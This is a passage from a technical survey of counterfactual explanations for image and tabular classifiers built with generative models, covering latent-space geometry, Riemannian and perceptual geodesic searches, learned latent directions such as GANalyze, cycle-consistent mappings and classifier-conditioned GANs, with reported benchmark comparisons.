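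In GANs trained on faces, the directions with the largest eigenvalues included those that change head direction, sex and age. The plain step magnifies these directions, so if the classifier depends even weakly on apparent age, the face could end up looking much older or younger. Most users would not notice the imbalance by moving in random directions, because each random direction mixes all the eigenvectors and changes the image at a similar, moderate rate.

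Other evidence suggests that the latent space is not strongly curved. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on CelebA and on photographs of house numbers, so straight lines in the latent space were close to geodesics. Low curvature is compatible with unequal directions. If G were linear, M would be the same everywhere and every straight line would be a geodesic, but some directions could still change the image far more than others. Wang and Ponce also found that the metric is similar at different codes. The correlation between metrics, on a logarithmic scale, averaged 0.93 in BigGAN but only 0.64 to 0.73 in the original latent space of the StyleGAN models. For many image generators, the unequal directions probably matter more than the curvature, and a single averaged metric might provide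 much of the correction.

### Why plain steps stay near the data

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, argue that the plain step has the advantage that it can keep the search near realistic images. When the code moves by η · Jᵀ∇f, the image moves by about η · JJᵀ∇f, so a latent search is a pixel search with the gradient multiplied by JJᵀ. If JJᵀ is tiny in the directions that lead away from realistic images, the search hardly moves in those directions.

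They prove this for normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose codes have as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The proof assumes the data fill a thin layer of thickness δ around the data manifold. A well-trained flow has to place nearly all its probability inside that layer. Since its codes come from a Gaussian of ordinary width, it must compress the directions perpendicular to the manifold. If a one-unit change in the code moves the image only 0.001 units off the manifold, JJᵀ multiplies the gradient in that direction by 0.001², or one millionth. This factor approaches zero as δ does.

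A test of the argument used data along a helix in three-dimensional space, where the true manifold is known. Over 1,000 successful searches in each space, the median distance from the final point to the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps in the original space and 0.01 for steps in the flow's latent space. On CelebA, adversarial examples were as close to the training photographs as ordinary images were in pixel distance, but farther away in distance between latent codes. The compression explains this, because inverting the flow magnifies small movements off the manifold.

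A flow is exactly invertible, so each image has one code, and the generator recovers that image exactly from its code. The result about staying near the manifold is only approximate, even for flows, because it assumes small steps, good training and data that lie in a very thin layer.

For GANs and autoencoders, including VAEs, Dombrowski and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold. A GAN with mode collapse violates this assumption. The encoding is also approximate. An autoencoder's encoder inverts its decoder on the data only if training is perfect and the code has the same dimension as the data. A GAN may have no unique code for a photograph, and the methods that search for a code are not guaranteed to find one.

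This argument is in tension with the corrected step, which changes the image in proportion to J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f. This is the part of the pixel gradient that the generator can reproduce, without rescaling any direction. For a GAN with a 512-number code, the correction still removes most pixel noise. But for a flow, J is square and invertible, so the matrix product before ∇f is the identity, and the corrected step is, to first order, the same pixel step that produces adversarial examples. The uneven scaling that exaggerates a head turn also suppresses noise, so a method that removes the scaling needs another way to stay near the data.

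### Riemannian traversal

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, use the decoder's uncertainty for this purpose. Their VAE decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every data value, and the average metric, which Arvanitidis and colleagues derived, is

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. The second term is large where the uncertainty rises steeply. Inverting M then shrinks the part of a step that leads into poorly known territory. An ordinary network gives arbitrary values of σ far from its training codes, so they compute it with a radial basis function network, which makes σ grow with distance from those codes.

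The method, RSGD, rescales every step to a length of 0.1 in the latent space, so the metric affects only its direction. A variant, RSGD-C, measures distance between data points by how much the target classifier's last hidden layer changes.

On an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, plain searches strayed from the data, while the metric made paths across the hole long. Searches in the latent space of a normalizing flow went straight through the hole. Dombrowski and colleagues' result concerns movement away from the manifold, so it gives little assurance that a search will avoid gaps within it.

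The other two datasets were tables of census records, with 13 features used to predict income, and credit records, with 10 features. On the census data, after 100 steps without a distance term, the average distance from a successful counterfactual to the nearest training record was 0.33 for the plain search and 0.06 for RSGD. The average distance from the original record was 2.58 for the plain search and 0.79 for RSGD. RSGD succeeded 96% of the time after 100 steps and 70% after 50, while the plain search succeeded 99% of the time in both cases. On the credit data the benefit was smaller. The distance to the nearest record was 0.026 for the plain search and 0.021 for RSGD, and the success rates were 100% and 92%.

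Part of the gap on the census data comes from the fixed number of steps, since the plain search becomes confident sooner and then keeps going. Adding a REVISE-style distance term reduced the plain search's 0.33 to 0.13. But when Pegios and colleagues compared the first points to reach the same confidence, the RSGD points were still closer to the data. Using the classifier's features, as RSGD-C does, brought no clear benefit. RSGD-C performed about as well as RSGD on the census data, and on the credit data it ended farther from the original at equal confidence.

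### Robust perceptual geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, apply the geometry to images and replace pixel distance with distance between the features of an adversarially trained network. Such a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, so small perturbations have less effect on its features. They use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, separate from the target classifier. The metric sums JₕᵀJₕ over several layers, with weights that account for layer size, where Jₕ is the Jacobian of a layer's features with respect to the pixels. They then use the generator's Jacobian to pull this metric back to the latent space.

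They made this choice because pixel distance matches human judgements of similarity poorly, and because a powerful generator can exploit the weaknesses of ordinary features to make images that only appear close to the original. Studies have also found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow visible structure more closely.

The method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), optimizes a whole path at once:

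1. Encode the original image and any example of the target class, and place a series of codes on the straight line between them.
2. Hold both ends fixed and adjust the codes in between for 200 steps, minimizing the squared feature differences between neighbouring images. This approximates a geodesic.
3. Release the far end and add the classifier loss for another 300 steps, multiplying its weight by 5 every 50 steps. At the same intervals, move the end of the path back to the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

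The increasing weight matters because the path term pulls the endpoint back towards the original. With a constant weight of 0.0001, only 37% of the endpoints kept the target class, compared with 95% when the weight started at 0.0001 and increased.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method with StyleGAN generators on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. The table gives their results for animal faces, where the classifiers distinguish cats, dogs and wild animals. "Plain gradient" is the latent search of Dombrowski and colleagues, without a distance term.

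| | REVISE | Plain gradient | RSGD | RSGD-C | PCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 0.73 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.14 |
| Robust-feature distance | 2.70 | 2.90 | 1.85 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| LPIPS | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| FID | 18.5 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Reached the target class | 98% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 95% |

REVISE finds the closest counterfactuals in pixel distance, but PCG's are almost nine times closer than REVISE's when distance is measured in robust features. The robust-feature distance favours PCG because PCG optimizes a similar quantity, even though the evaluation uses a different robust network. The distance also relies on a linear approximation of the features around the original image, which is rough when a cat becomes a dog. PCG also scores better on LPIPS and FID, which are more independent evidence.

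The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the robust metric. PCG starts with a real example of the target class, while the other methods start only from the original. The RSGD baseline also lacks the uncertainty term that kept the original method near the data, because a GAN has no σ(z).

By the formula, a change that leaves the robust features unaltered has zero length, which is also a problem for the claim that the metric makes adversarial directions long. Robust features can expose a large visible change that ordinary features miss, but they cannot by themselves prevent an invisible change that fools the target classifier. PCG's starting example may do more to prevent that. A separate check supports the results. In the features of another robust network, PCG's counterfactuals were on average closer to training images of the target class than to other images, while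 REVISE's were not.

### Computing cost and the choice of metric

Correcting every step is slow. Computing the full metric takes time proportional to the length of the code, and each step then requires solving a system of equations. Zaher and colleagues' version of RSGD solves this system iteratively, using products with the Jacobian instead of the full matrix. It took 5.7 minutes per image on one H100 GPU, compared with 1.6 for the plain search and 3.4 for PCG with a path length of 10. PCG avoids the system of equations by differentiating the feature distances directly, but it has to run every image on the path through the generator and the robust network, and it took 10.9 minutes with a path length of 25. Many methods still use the plain step, including Goldwasser and Hooker's 2025 method.

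RSGD also needs reliable uncertainty estimates, and Pegios and colleagues note that existing methods for obtaining them work only for low-dimensional data. PCG needs a robust network suited to the images. For example, a network trained on ImageNet may measure similarity between chest X-rays poorly.

Whoever produces the explanation must choose the metric, because the classifier does not determine it. Even RSGD-C, which uses the classifier's own features, depends on choosing to measure ordinary distance in the last hidden layer. Suppose an age classifier responds to both grey hair and wrinkles. Grey hair changes many pixels, so a search that penalizes pixel distance may add wrinkles instead. A search using features very sensitive to skin texture may turn the hair grey. Someone who saw only one of these images could easily attribute the choice between grey hair and wrinkles to the classifier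 rather than the metric.

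## Learning one latent direction or mapping for all images

All the searches described so far run separately for each image. Explaining a smile classifier on 10,000 portraits takes 10,000 searches, and someone then has to look through the results to find what they have in common. The alternative is to learn one change from many latent codes and apply it to any new code. In the simplest case, the change is a fixed direction θ, so each code z becomes z + αθ, where α sets how far to move. A more flexible version trains a small network that takes a code and returns the changed code.

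### The GANalyze objective

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) learned such a direction in *GANalyze* to find out what makes a photograph memorable. Some pictures are reliably easier to remember than others, but memorability is harder to describe in words than a smile.

The generator is BigGAN, trained on ImageNet photographs, which takes a class label y, such as "cheeseburger", along with the code z. An assessor A, a network that returns a score instead of a class, replaces the target classifier. The assessor here is MemNet, trained to predict memorability from 60,000 photographs that people had seen in memory tests. *Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between MemNet's predictions and human scores. The human scores themselves are consistent only up to 0.68, so MemNet is close to the highest correlation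 it could be expected to reach.

Both networks stay fixed, and training adjusts only θ, to minimize

average over z, y and α of [ A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α) ]²

An edit should change the image's score by α, so α = −0.1 should lower it by 0.1. Goetschalckx and colleagues sampled 400,000 codes, each with a random class and an α between −0.5 and 0.5. The class stays fixed during an edit, so the direction cannot raise the score by turning a tree into a person. Every starting image comes from the generator, so its code is known exactly and the method doesn't need inversion (finding a code for a real photograph).

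A linear approximation shows what kind of average θ is. Let v(z) be the gradient of the assessor's score with respect to the code. For small α, the edit changes the score by about α · v(z)ᵀθ, so training minimizes a multiple of

average over z of ( v(z)ᵀθ − 1 )²

The goal of this least-squares problem is to find a single direction along which the score rises at a rate of 1 from every starting code.

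Suppose a code has two numbers, one that adds glasses to a face and one that adds wrinkles. An age classifier's score depends only on glasses for half the faces, where v = (1, 0), and only on wrinkles for the other half, where v = (0, 1). The direction θ = (1, 1) then solves the problem with no error, but it adds both glasses and wrinkles to every face when each prediction depends on only one of them. If glasses instead raise the score on half the faces and lower it equally on the rest, the best shared θ is zero and changes nothing, even though the classifier uses glasses on every face. A separate search for each image would reveal the dependence in both cases.

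### What changes along the memorability direction

Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the direction on 1,500 new codes from 750 ImageNet classes, with α at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. MemNet's score rose with α at an average slope of 0.68, where perfect control would give 1. In the linear approximation, the average slope reaches 1 only if every image responds equally, so differences between images probably explain part of the shortfall.

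As α increased, the main object usually grew larger and moved towards the centre. Objects whose class allowed it, such as snakes, necklaces and cheeseburgers, became rounder or squarer. Clutter disappeared, colours became brighter and often redder, and dogs' eyes sometimes became more expressive. Goetschalckx and colleagues first noticed these changes by eye and then measured all of them except the eyes, using an object-segmentation network for size, position and shape. Because moving in one direction changes all these attributes together, the images do not show how much each contributes. The developers of StylEx, a later method, criticise GANalyze for changing all attributes at once.

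The edits could have raised the score by making the images look artificial. To check, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed people a generated image beside a real photograph of the same class for 1.6 seconds and asked which was fake. They detected no effect of α on how often people were right (estimated coefficient −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.18). For any coefficient in that interval, accuracy would change by at most about three percentage points between α = −0.2 and α = 0.2.

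That result applies to short walks. In *CogBlender*, Dang, He and colleagues (2026) ran GANalyze as a baseline for their own method, with five target levels from lowest to highest memorability. Predicted memorability still rose steeply, but image quality dropped severely. Most of the change was zooming, which in one example distorted a dog's face. Those targets probably required much longer walks than the original test did.

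### The memory game

MemNet's score could rise without any effect on human memory, as it would for an adversarial example. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore had online workers play a memory game with the generated images. Players saw a series of 215 images for 0.6 seconds each and pressed a key when they recognised a repeat. Sixty were test images that reappeared after 34 to 139 other images. No player saw two versions of the same original.

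Recognition improved with every step of α. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of recognition (the logarithm of the chance of recognising a repeat divided by the chance of missing it) rose by 1.92 for each increase of 1 in α, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.71 to 2.12. The paper reports this as a rise of 0.19 per 0.01 of α, but a coefficient of 1.92 implies 0.19 per 0.1. It uses the correct scale for a similar experiment on aesthetics, where it reports a coefficient of 0.72 as 0.07 per 0.1.

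Between α = −0.2 and α = 0.2, the log-odds rise by 0.77, which would raise a recognition rate from 60% to about 76%. Under the printed wording, the rate would instead exceed 99.9%.

The versions of an image differ only in how far its code moved, so the experiment gives good evidence that moving along θ causes people to remember the image better, but it doesn't show which part of the change is responsible. Larger objects, brighter images and more central subjects all went with better recognition, but these features increase together. Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to isolate object size by training another direction with an assessor that measures only that. They chose α from −0.8 to 0.8 to match the earlier enlargement by eye. The coefficient was 0.11, or 0.18 over the whole range, which is roughly a quarter of the effect of the memorability direction, so size alone is unlikely to explain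 the result.

The game also does not show which features MemNet uses. If the generator happens to brighten backgrounds whenever it enlarges objects, the brighter background could help people remember a picture even though MemNet ignores it. MemNet could also respond to a texture that no player notices. Testing whether MemNet uses object size would require running it on the images with enlarged objects and recording its scores.

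A traversal can explain the assessor correctly without making images more memorable to people. If MemNet relied on a meaningless pattern, a faithful traversal would show that pattern, and players of the memory game would remember the images no better. The traversal would fail the memory test, even though it would show someone auditing MemNet the flaw they were looking for.

### Linear and nonlinear movements

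A fixed direction assumes that the same step works from every code. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, tested this with edits they could define exactly, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They edited a generated image with ordinary image processing and trained the latent movement to reproduce the result, so they needed no assessor. The fixed direction worked about as well as their nonlinear version, a network that makes one small step and runs repeatedly on its own output. They also considered z + α · NN(z), where a network NN computes the direction from the code, but found that the network learns to return the same direction for every code.

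*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) reports that images deteriorate along long linear paths. The learned nonlinear paths of Jahanian and colleagues, if followed far enough, lead every starting image of a class to the same distorted image.

Jahanian and colleagues also found that one direction can affect classes very differently. A "redness" direction recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. Another direction turned red sports cars blue, but not fire engines. They suggest this is because nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red. So if a shared direction leaves some images unchanged, the cause may be the generator rather than the classifier.

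Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, nevertheless used the form z + α · NN(z) with GANalyze's objective. They ran both methods on BigGAN and compared how steeply the assessor's score rises with α:

| Slope of the assessor's score | GANalyze, original test | GANalyze, run by Kocasari and colleagues | Direction chosen from the code |
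|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | 0.68 | 0.522 | 0.901 |
| Emotional valence (how positive an image feels) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 1.017 |
| Aesthetics | 0.72 | 0.268 | 0.615 |

The original slopes are not directly comparable with the others, because Kocasari and colleagues trained on half as many codes and tested α up to ±0.5, where scores are more likely to level off. In their own comparison, the code-dependent direction had a clearly stronger effect. A network that ignored the code could do no better than the best fixed θ, so either the network used the code or the GANalyze run did not reach its best direction. The first explanation is plausible because making a dog more memorable may take a different change from making a volcano more memorable, whereas zooming requires much the same step for every image. The code-dependent direction also gave slightly worse image quality, with an FID of 61.56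 for memorability against 54.7 for GANalyze.

Kocasari and colleagues mainly aimed to find several ways of raising the same score. They trained k networks together and penalized the cosine similarity between the networks' outputs, which is high when two vectors point the same way. With three or five directions, the assessor's score rose by an average of 0.08, but with ten it rose by only 0.02.

These directions show that an assessor's score can rise in several ways, but each direction may also include changes that don't affect the score. With three directions, the average cosine distance was 1.3, and a distance above 1 means that two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Much of each direction must therefore consist of changes that the others lack or reverse. The penalty favors these differences whether or not they affect the score.

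Different methods can learn different directions for the same property. With the same generator and emotional valence assessor, GANalyze learned a direction that made objects smaller and less central as the score rose, while Kocasari and colleagues learned one that made them larger and more central. Neither set of images therefore shows how object size affects the assessor's score.

### Cycle-consistent mappings

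*Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) applies the idea to classifiers with discrete classes. Its method, C3LT, trains two small networks for a pair of classes, such as 4 and 9. The network g maps the latent code of a 4 to the code of a 9, and h maps it back. The classifier and generator stay fixed during training.

1. Encode an image of a 4 to get z = E(x), or sample a code that the generator turns into a 4.
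2. Decode g(z) to get the counterfactual image x′.
3. Decode h(g(z)) to get the returned image, which should match the original 4.
4. Adjust g and h to reduce a weighted sum of four losses, and do the same for images of 9s with g and h swapped.

The classification loss is the cross-entropy for the target class. The proximity loss penalises pixel differences between x and x′ and favours changes that are small in area. The cycle loss compares the returned image with the original by code, pixels and the features of a trained network. An adversarial loss, as in GAN training, keeps both generated images realistic.

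The cycle loss prevents g from mapping every 4 to the same 9, which could satisfy the classification loss. Because h could not recover the individual 4s from that single 9, g has to preserve information such as slant and stroke width. However, the cycle loss made only a modest difference when Khorram and Li added the losses one at a time on MNIST. The average pixel change was 0.113 with the classification loss alone, 0.076 after adding the proximity loss and 0.069 after adding the cycle loss. Adding the adversarial loss then lowered the FID from 29.95 to 22.83.

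Once trained, C3LT needs only one pass through the encoder, g and the generator. Khorram and Li measured about 9 millionths of a second per digit, compared with 68 seconds for CEM, which optimizes the pixels of each image separately. The gap is partly because C3LT processed 256 images at once and CEM only one, and C3LT's time excludes training. C3LT would still be far faster for anyone with thousands of images to explain. It also reached the target class for 99.9% of digits, compared with 46.9% for CEM.

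CEM doesn't search a latent space, so that comparison cannot separate the benefit of a learned mapping from the benefit of a generator. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (*Looking in the Mirror*, 2025) compared C3LT with REVISE, the per-image latent search from Joshi and colleagues, while testing their own method. They also blurred each counterfactual and classified it again, because blurring tends to destroy adversarial noise. Fashion-MNIST in the table is a set of small greyscale images of clothes.

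| | REVISE, MNIST | C3LT, MNIST | REVISE, Fashion-MNIST | C3LT, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as the target | 2% | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Classified as the target after blurring | 15% | 79% | 8% | 87% |
| No counterfactual found | 9.77% | 0% | 0.83% | 0% |
| Pixel distance (L1) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| FID | 1.96 | 8.95 | 5.65 | 11.55 |

REVISE's 2% success rate is hard to believe, because its search failed to find a counterfactual for fewer than 10% of digits and other groups' versions of REVISE did far better on MNIST. Its low distances and FID are also weak evidence, since so few of its images were classified as the target. The table is better evidence about C3LT. About a fifth of C3LT's digits were no longer classified as the target after blurring, so some of its success on MNIST may depend on fine detail that a person would not notice.

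Khorram and Li tested more directly whether C3LT's images depend on the classifier. They trained a digit classifier without any 9s, then tried to use C3LT to turn 4s into 9s. It produced meaningless shapes, although it turned 4s into 1s normally. An image-translation method that ignores the classifier would have produced ordinary 9s. This check is useful, but a classifier trained without one class is extremely faulty, and the test might not reveal a subtler fault.

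C3LT also works with large generators. In 256-by-256-pixel images that BigGAN generated from known latent codes, it turned leopards into tigers and roosters into hens while mostly keeping the background. Chowdhury and colleagues tested C3LT on real faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and found that it opened or closed the mouth as intended but did not always preserve the person's identity.

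C3LT's biggest practical limit is the number of classes, because each pair of classes needs its own g and h. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet form 499,500. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) report that C3LT reached the target class 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but used 481 million parameters. Their own model, which takes the two classes as inputs, used 39 million. *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (2022) describes a similar solution in latent space, a single network that takes a code and any desired set of attributes and returns the new code.

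C3LT also gives less control than GANalyze. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* that a C3LT user can choose a class but not a confidence level. A GANalyze user can vary α to see a score rise gradually, and can inspect the movement itself because it is a single vector.

### Summary and speed against detail

A shared direction is a useful summary because one can apply it to a whole dataset and look for what changes. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) did this with a diffusion autoencoder, which has a latent code like a VAE's but decodes it with a diffusion model. They found each direction from a single image and, for each new face, chose only the distance to move along it. One direction changed the predicted age group of 96% of CelebA-HQ faces, and another changed the smile prediction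 for 97.5%. The pixel changes for the smile direction, averaged over many faces, were concentrated on the lips and teeth.

But a direction that works for nearly every image can change different features in different images. The age direction altered one woman's skin and mouth, but on two men it mainly altered the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that moustaches are more common in photographs of older people. The average map for age combines such changes, so it may not match the changes in any single face.

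The choice of source image also affected how the counterfactuals looked. Five source images gave five age directions that flipped an average of 96.4% of predictions, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, but they changed the skin, eyes and chin in visibly different ways. On chest X-rays, a single direction changed about 91% of predictions for fluid around the lungs but only 75% for lung lesions. Finding counterfactuals for the remaining quarter of the lesion predictions would require a separate search.

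## Training a GAN on the classifier's own output

The counterfactual methods described so far train the generator without the target classifier. They use the classifier only afterwards, to guide a search, find a shared direction or learn a mapping between codes. The alternative is to train the generator with the classifier's help. A conditional generator can take the desired classifier output as a second input, alongside the latent code, and return the altered image in one pass. The user can then choose a confidence level, which C3LT doesn't allow, without running a search for every image.

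### ExplainGAN

Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *ExplainGAN*, trained a generator with the classifier's signal, though without a choice of confidence level. Their method works for classifiers with two classes. An encoder turns the photograph x into a code, and the generator turns the code into a reconstruction, a transformed version t for the opposite class, and a mask that marks where the photograph should change. The final image takes the masked area from t and everything else from the photograph:

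(1 − mask) · x + mask · t

During training, the fixed classifier scores this composite, and its gradient adjusts the encoder and generator so that the composite receives the opposite label. Two discriminators, one for each class, keep the images realistic. Further penalties favour a small, smooth mask with values close to 0 or 1.

For a classifier of faces with and without glasses, the mask covered little more than the glasses, and in one portrait it left out the hair that fell across them. A small mask makes the change easy to find, but the penalty on mask size discourages changes that alter most of a face, such as ageing, even if the classifier depends on them. ExplainGAN also returns only one altered image, so the user cannot watch the prediction change gradually.

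To test the images, Samangouei and colleagues retrained the classifier on generated images alone and measured its accuracy on real ones. Accuracy stayed close to the original for digits, heart ultrasounds and glasses, and dropped further for other face labels. High accuracy means the images contain what distinguishes the two classes. It is weak evidence about the target classifier, because a good image-translation model trained without that classifier could do just as well.

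### A bin number as the condition

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) let the user request a particular probability by specifying a change δ in the classifier's output for a photograph x. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and give the generator the number of the desired bin.

1. Run the target classifier to get f(x).
2. Encode the photograph to get the code E(x).
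3. Find the number c of the bin that contains f(x) + δ.
4. Generate the image x_δ = G(E(x), c).

Repeating the last step with every bin number produces a series of images from one end of the classifier's range to the other. The series looks like a latent traversal, but the latent code stays fixed and only the condition changes. xGEM instead changes the code, which is its generator's only input.

Suppose there are ten bins, numbered from 0, and the classifier gives a portrait a 0.23 probability of smiling, which puts it in bin 2. A request to raise this probability by 0.5 has a target of 0.73, so the condition changes from 2 to 7. A request to raise it by 0.55 has a target of 0.78, which is also in bin 7, so it returns exactly the same image.

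The image for bin 7 depends only on the code and the number 7, so the method can make it without first making those for bins 3 to 6. It has no step size to choose and cannot get stuck partway. But a single pass may miss the desired classifier output, while a search can keep going until it reaches it, so the user has to check each generated image with the classifier.

The classifier's output is binned to make conditioning easier for the GAN. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), whose later method *DISSECT* builds on this one, note that conditional GANs usually have more trouble with continuous conditions than with discrete ones. The bin number enters each of the generator's five main blocks through conditional batch normalization, which standardizes the block's features, then rescales and shifts them by amounts learned for that bin.

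Narrower bins give smoother series but need more data and memory. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on chest X-rays, used ten bins and sampled 2,500 to 3,000 training images for each. Conditional batch normalization works well only if each training batch contains a balanced mix of bins. Fewer images fit in a batch when the images are larger, so there must be fewer bins, and the changes between neighbouring images become more abrupt.

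### The losses

The generated images have to look realistic, agree with the classifier and remain consistent with the original photograph. Singla and colleagues turn each requirement into a loss, and train the encoder, generator and discriminator together while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

Realism comes from a discriminator that judges an image together with a bin number. For a real photograph, this is the bin of the classifier's actual output, and for a generated image it is the requested bin. The discriminator computes a list of features φ(x) and then a score for bin k:

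D(x, k) = ψ(φ(x)) + sum over i < k of vᵢᵀφ(x)

The network ψ scores how real the image looks in general, and the sum scores how well it fits the bin. An ordinary projection discriminator, the design that Singla and colleagues adapted, learns a separate vector for each class, so nothing in its structure places bin 6 closer to bin 7 than to bin 0. In the ordinal version, each learned vector vᵢ corresponds to whether the classifier's output lies above bin i. The sums for bins 6 and 7 share six terms and differ by one term, while those for bins 2 and 7 differ by five.

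Because the discriminator learns from real photographs in each bin, it can also reward features that the classifier does not use. If most people in bin 9 of a smile classifier wear lipstick, the generator may add lipstick to make faces for that bin look more typical, even if lipstick has no effect on the classifier's output. A plain search with a frozen generator does not push images towards the typical member of a bin, although the generator may still associate smiles with lipstick.

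Agreement with the classifier comes mainly from a Kullback–Leibler term. With t for the target f(x) + δ and p for the classifier's output on the generated image, the penalty is

t · log(t/p) + (1 − t) · log((1 − t)/(1 − p))

In the example, the target is 0.73. If the classifier gives the new image 0.60, the penalty is about 0.037. If the generator fails to move the output from 0.23, the penalty is 0.56, about 15 times as large.

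This term differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a constant, so it has the same slope, which stays steep when the classifier's output is far from the target. For a target of 0.95 and a logit of −5, the magnitude of the slope with respect to the logit is 0.94. The 2021 paper prints the two probabilities in the opposite order. That hardly changes the penalty for an output of 0.60, which becomes 0.040, but it reduces the slope at a logit of −5 to about 0.05, so the 2019 order is safer for a new implementation.

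Two further losses keep the images consistent with the original:

reconstruction: ‖x − G(E(x), c₀)‖₁

cycle: ‖x − G(E(x_δ), c₀)‖₁

Here c₀ is the bin of the original photograph, and the bars denote the sum of absolute pixel differences. The reconstruction loss trains the generator to reproduce the photograph when the user requests no change. It does not directly constrain the image for bin 7, which could show a different person. As in C3LT, the cycle loss covers that case. Here it compares the photograph with the image produced by encoding the changed image and requesting the original bin.

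Training minimizes a weighted sum of these losses. In the main configuration, the adversarial and classifier losses each have weight 1, and the reconstruction and cycle losses each have weight 100. The classifier loss requires the gradient of f with respect to the image, because the error has to pass back through f to reach the generator. After training, the method needs only the classifier's outputs.

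### Comparison with a VAE search

Singla and colleagues trained explainers for two CelebA classifiers, one for smiling and one for young faces, on 128-by-128-pixel images. They compared the explainers with their own VAE-based version of xGEM. They measured FID, face verification and latent closeness, which is the percentage of generated images whose code is closer to the code of the original photograph than to that of any counterfactual made from another photograph.

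| | xGEM, smiling | Progressive Exaggeration, smiling | xGEM, young | Progressive Exaggeration, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, all images (lower is better) | 106.3 | 35.8 | 117.9 | 53.4 |
| FID, outputs of 0.9 or more | 111.0 | 46.9 | 115.2 | 67.6 |
| FID, outputs of 0.1 or less | 112.9 | 56.3 | 170.3 | 74.4 |
| Face verification | 0% | 85.3% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Latent closeness | 88.2% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 81.6% |

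For smiling, the two methods are equal on latent closeness, even though the face-recognition network never matched an xGEM image to its original. Singla and colleagues explain that VAE training favours closeness in the latent space and that the xGEM images were blurry. A blurry portrait can keep the pose, hair outline and colouring that distinguish its code from other people's, while losing the details around the eyes and mouth that face recognition relies on. The similar percentages show only that each image was closer to its own original than to other people's counterfactuals about equally often with the two methods.

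The 0% probably reflects the quality of this VAE more than the search method. Singla and colleagues took a public implementation that made 64-by-64 images, extended it to 128 by 128, and kept the default settings. If its reconstructions are too blurry for face recognition before any editing, even a perfect search would score 0%. The FID also depends on the VAE's image quality. The comparison shows that their GAN makes much better faces than this VAE, but it can't separate the benefit of conditioning on the classifier from the benefit of using a GAN.

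Across six face attributes, verification rates ranged from 72.2% for age to 87.3% for bangs. The lower rate for age is easier to interpret because ageing alters the whole face, while a smile mostly alters the mouth.

### What each loss contributes

For the young/old classifier, Singla and colleagues also trained versions of the network that differed in one weight. This table shows the most informative versions.

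| | FID, all images | Face verification | Latent closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main configuration | 53.4 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial weight 0 | 67.2 | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| KL weight 0 | 44.9 | 99.4% | 77.2% |
| Reconstruction and cycle weight 0 | 72.2 | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Reconstruction and cycle weight 1 | 61.6 | 5.5% | 32.2% |
| Reconstruction and cycle weight 10 | 65.7 | 88.8% | 71.5% |

Without the reconstruction and cycle losses, the generator no longer preserves identity. It can satisfy the other losses with any realistic face that receives the requested output from the classifier. Since one weight controls both losses, the experiment doesn't show how much each helps.

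Removing the KL term improves both FID and face verification, as expected if the term forces the generator to make changes it would otherwise avoid. An unchanged photograph scores well on both measures, so Singla and colleagues' plot of requested against actual classifier outputs is a better test of the KL term.

The adversarial loss lowers the FID from 67.2 to 53.4 but preserves identity less well. The other results are erratic. Face verification is 99.4%, 72.2%, 96.8% and 42.2% at KL weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, respectively. Raising the reconstruction weight from 10 to 100 lowers verification, although one would expect the opposite. Variation between training runs may explain part of this, so the moderate differences in the table are not a reliable guide to choosing the weights.

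### How closely the images follow the request

Singla and colleagues plotted requested against actual outputs and found almost perfect agreement for young/old and somewhat weaker agreement for smiling. Ghandeharioun and colleagues later ran the method independently as a baseline for DISSECT. With a smile classifier trained on CelebA, 99.2% of the generated images fell on the intended side of the decision boundary, and the correlation between requested and actual probabilities was 0.85.

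The mean squared error was 0.060, so a typical miss was about 0.24. A user who requests a probability of 0.73 might easily get 0.5 or 0.95. The method is therefore reliable for choosing a side of the boundary but gives only rough control over the probability. A user should label each image with the classifier's actual output, as Singla and colleagues do in their figures.

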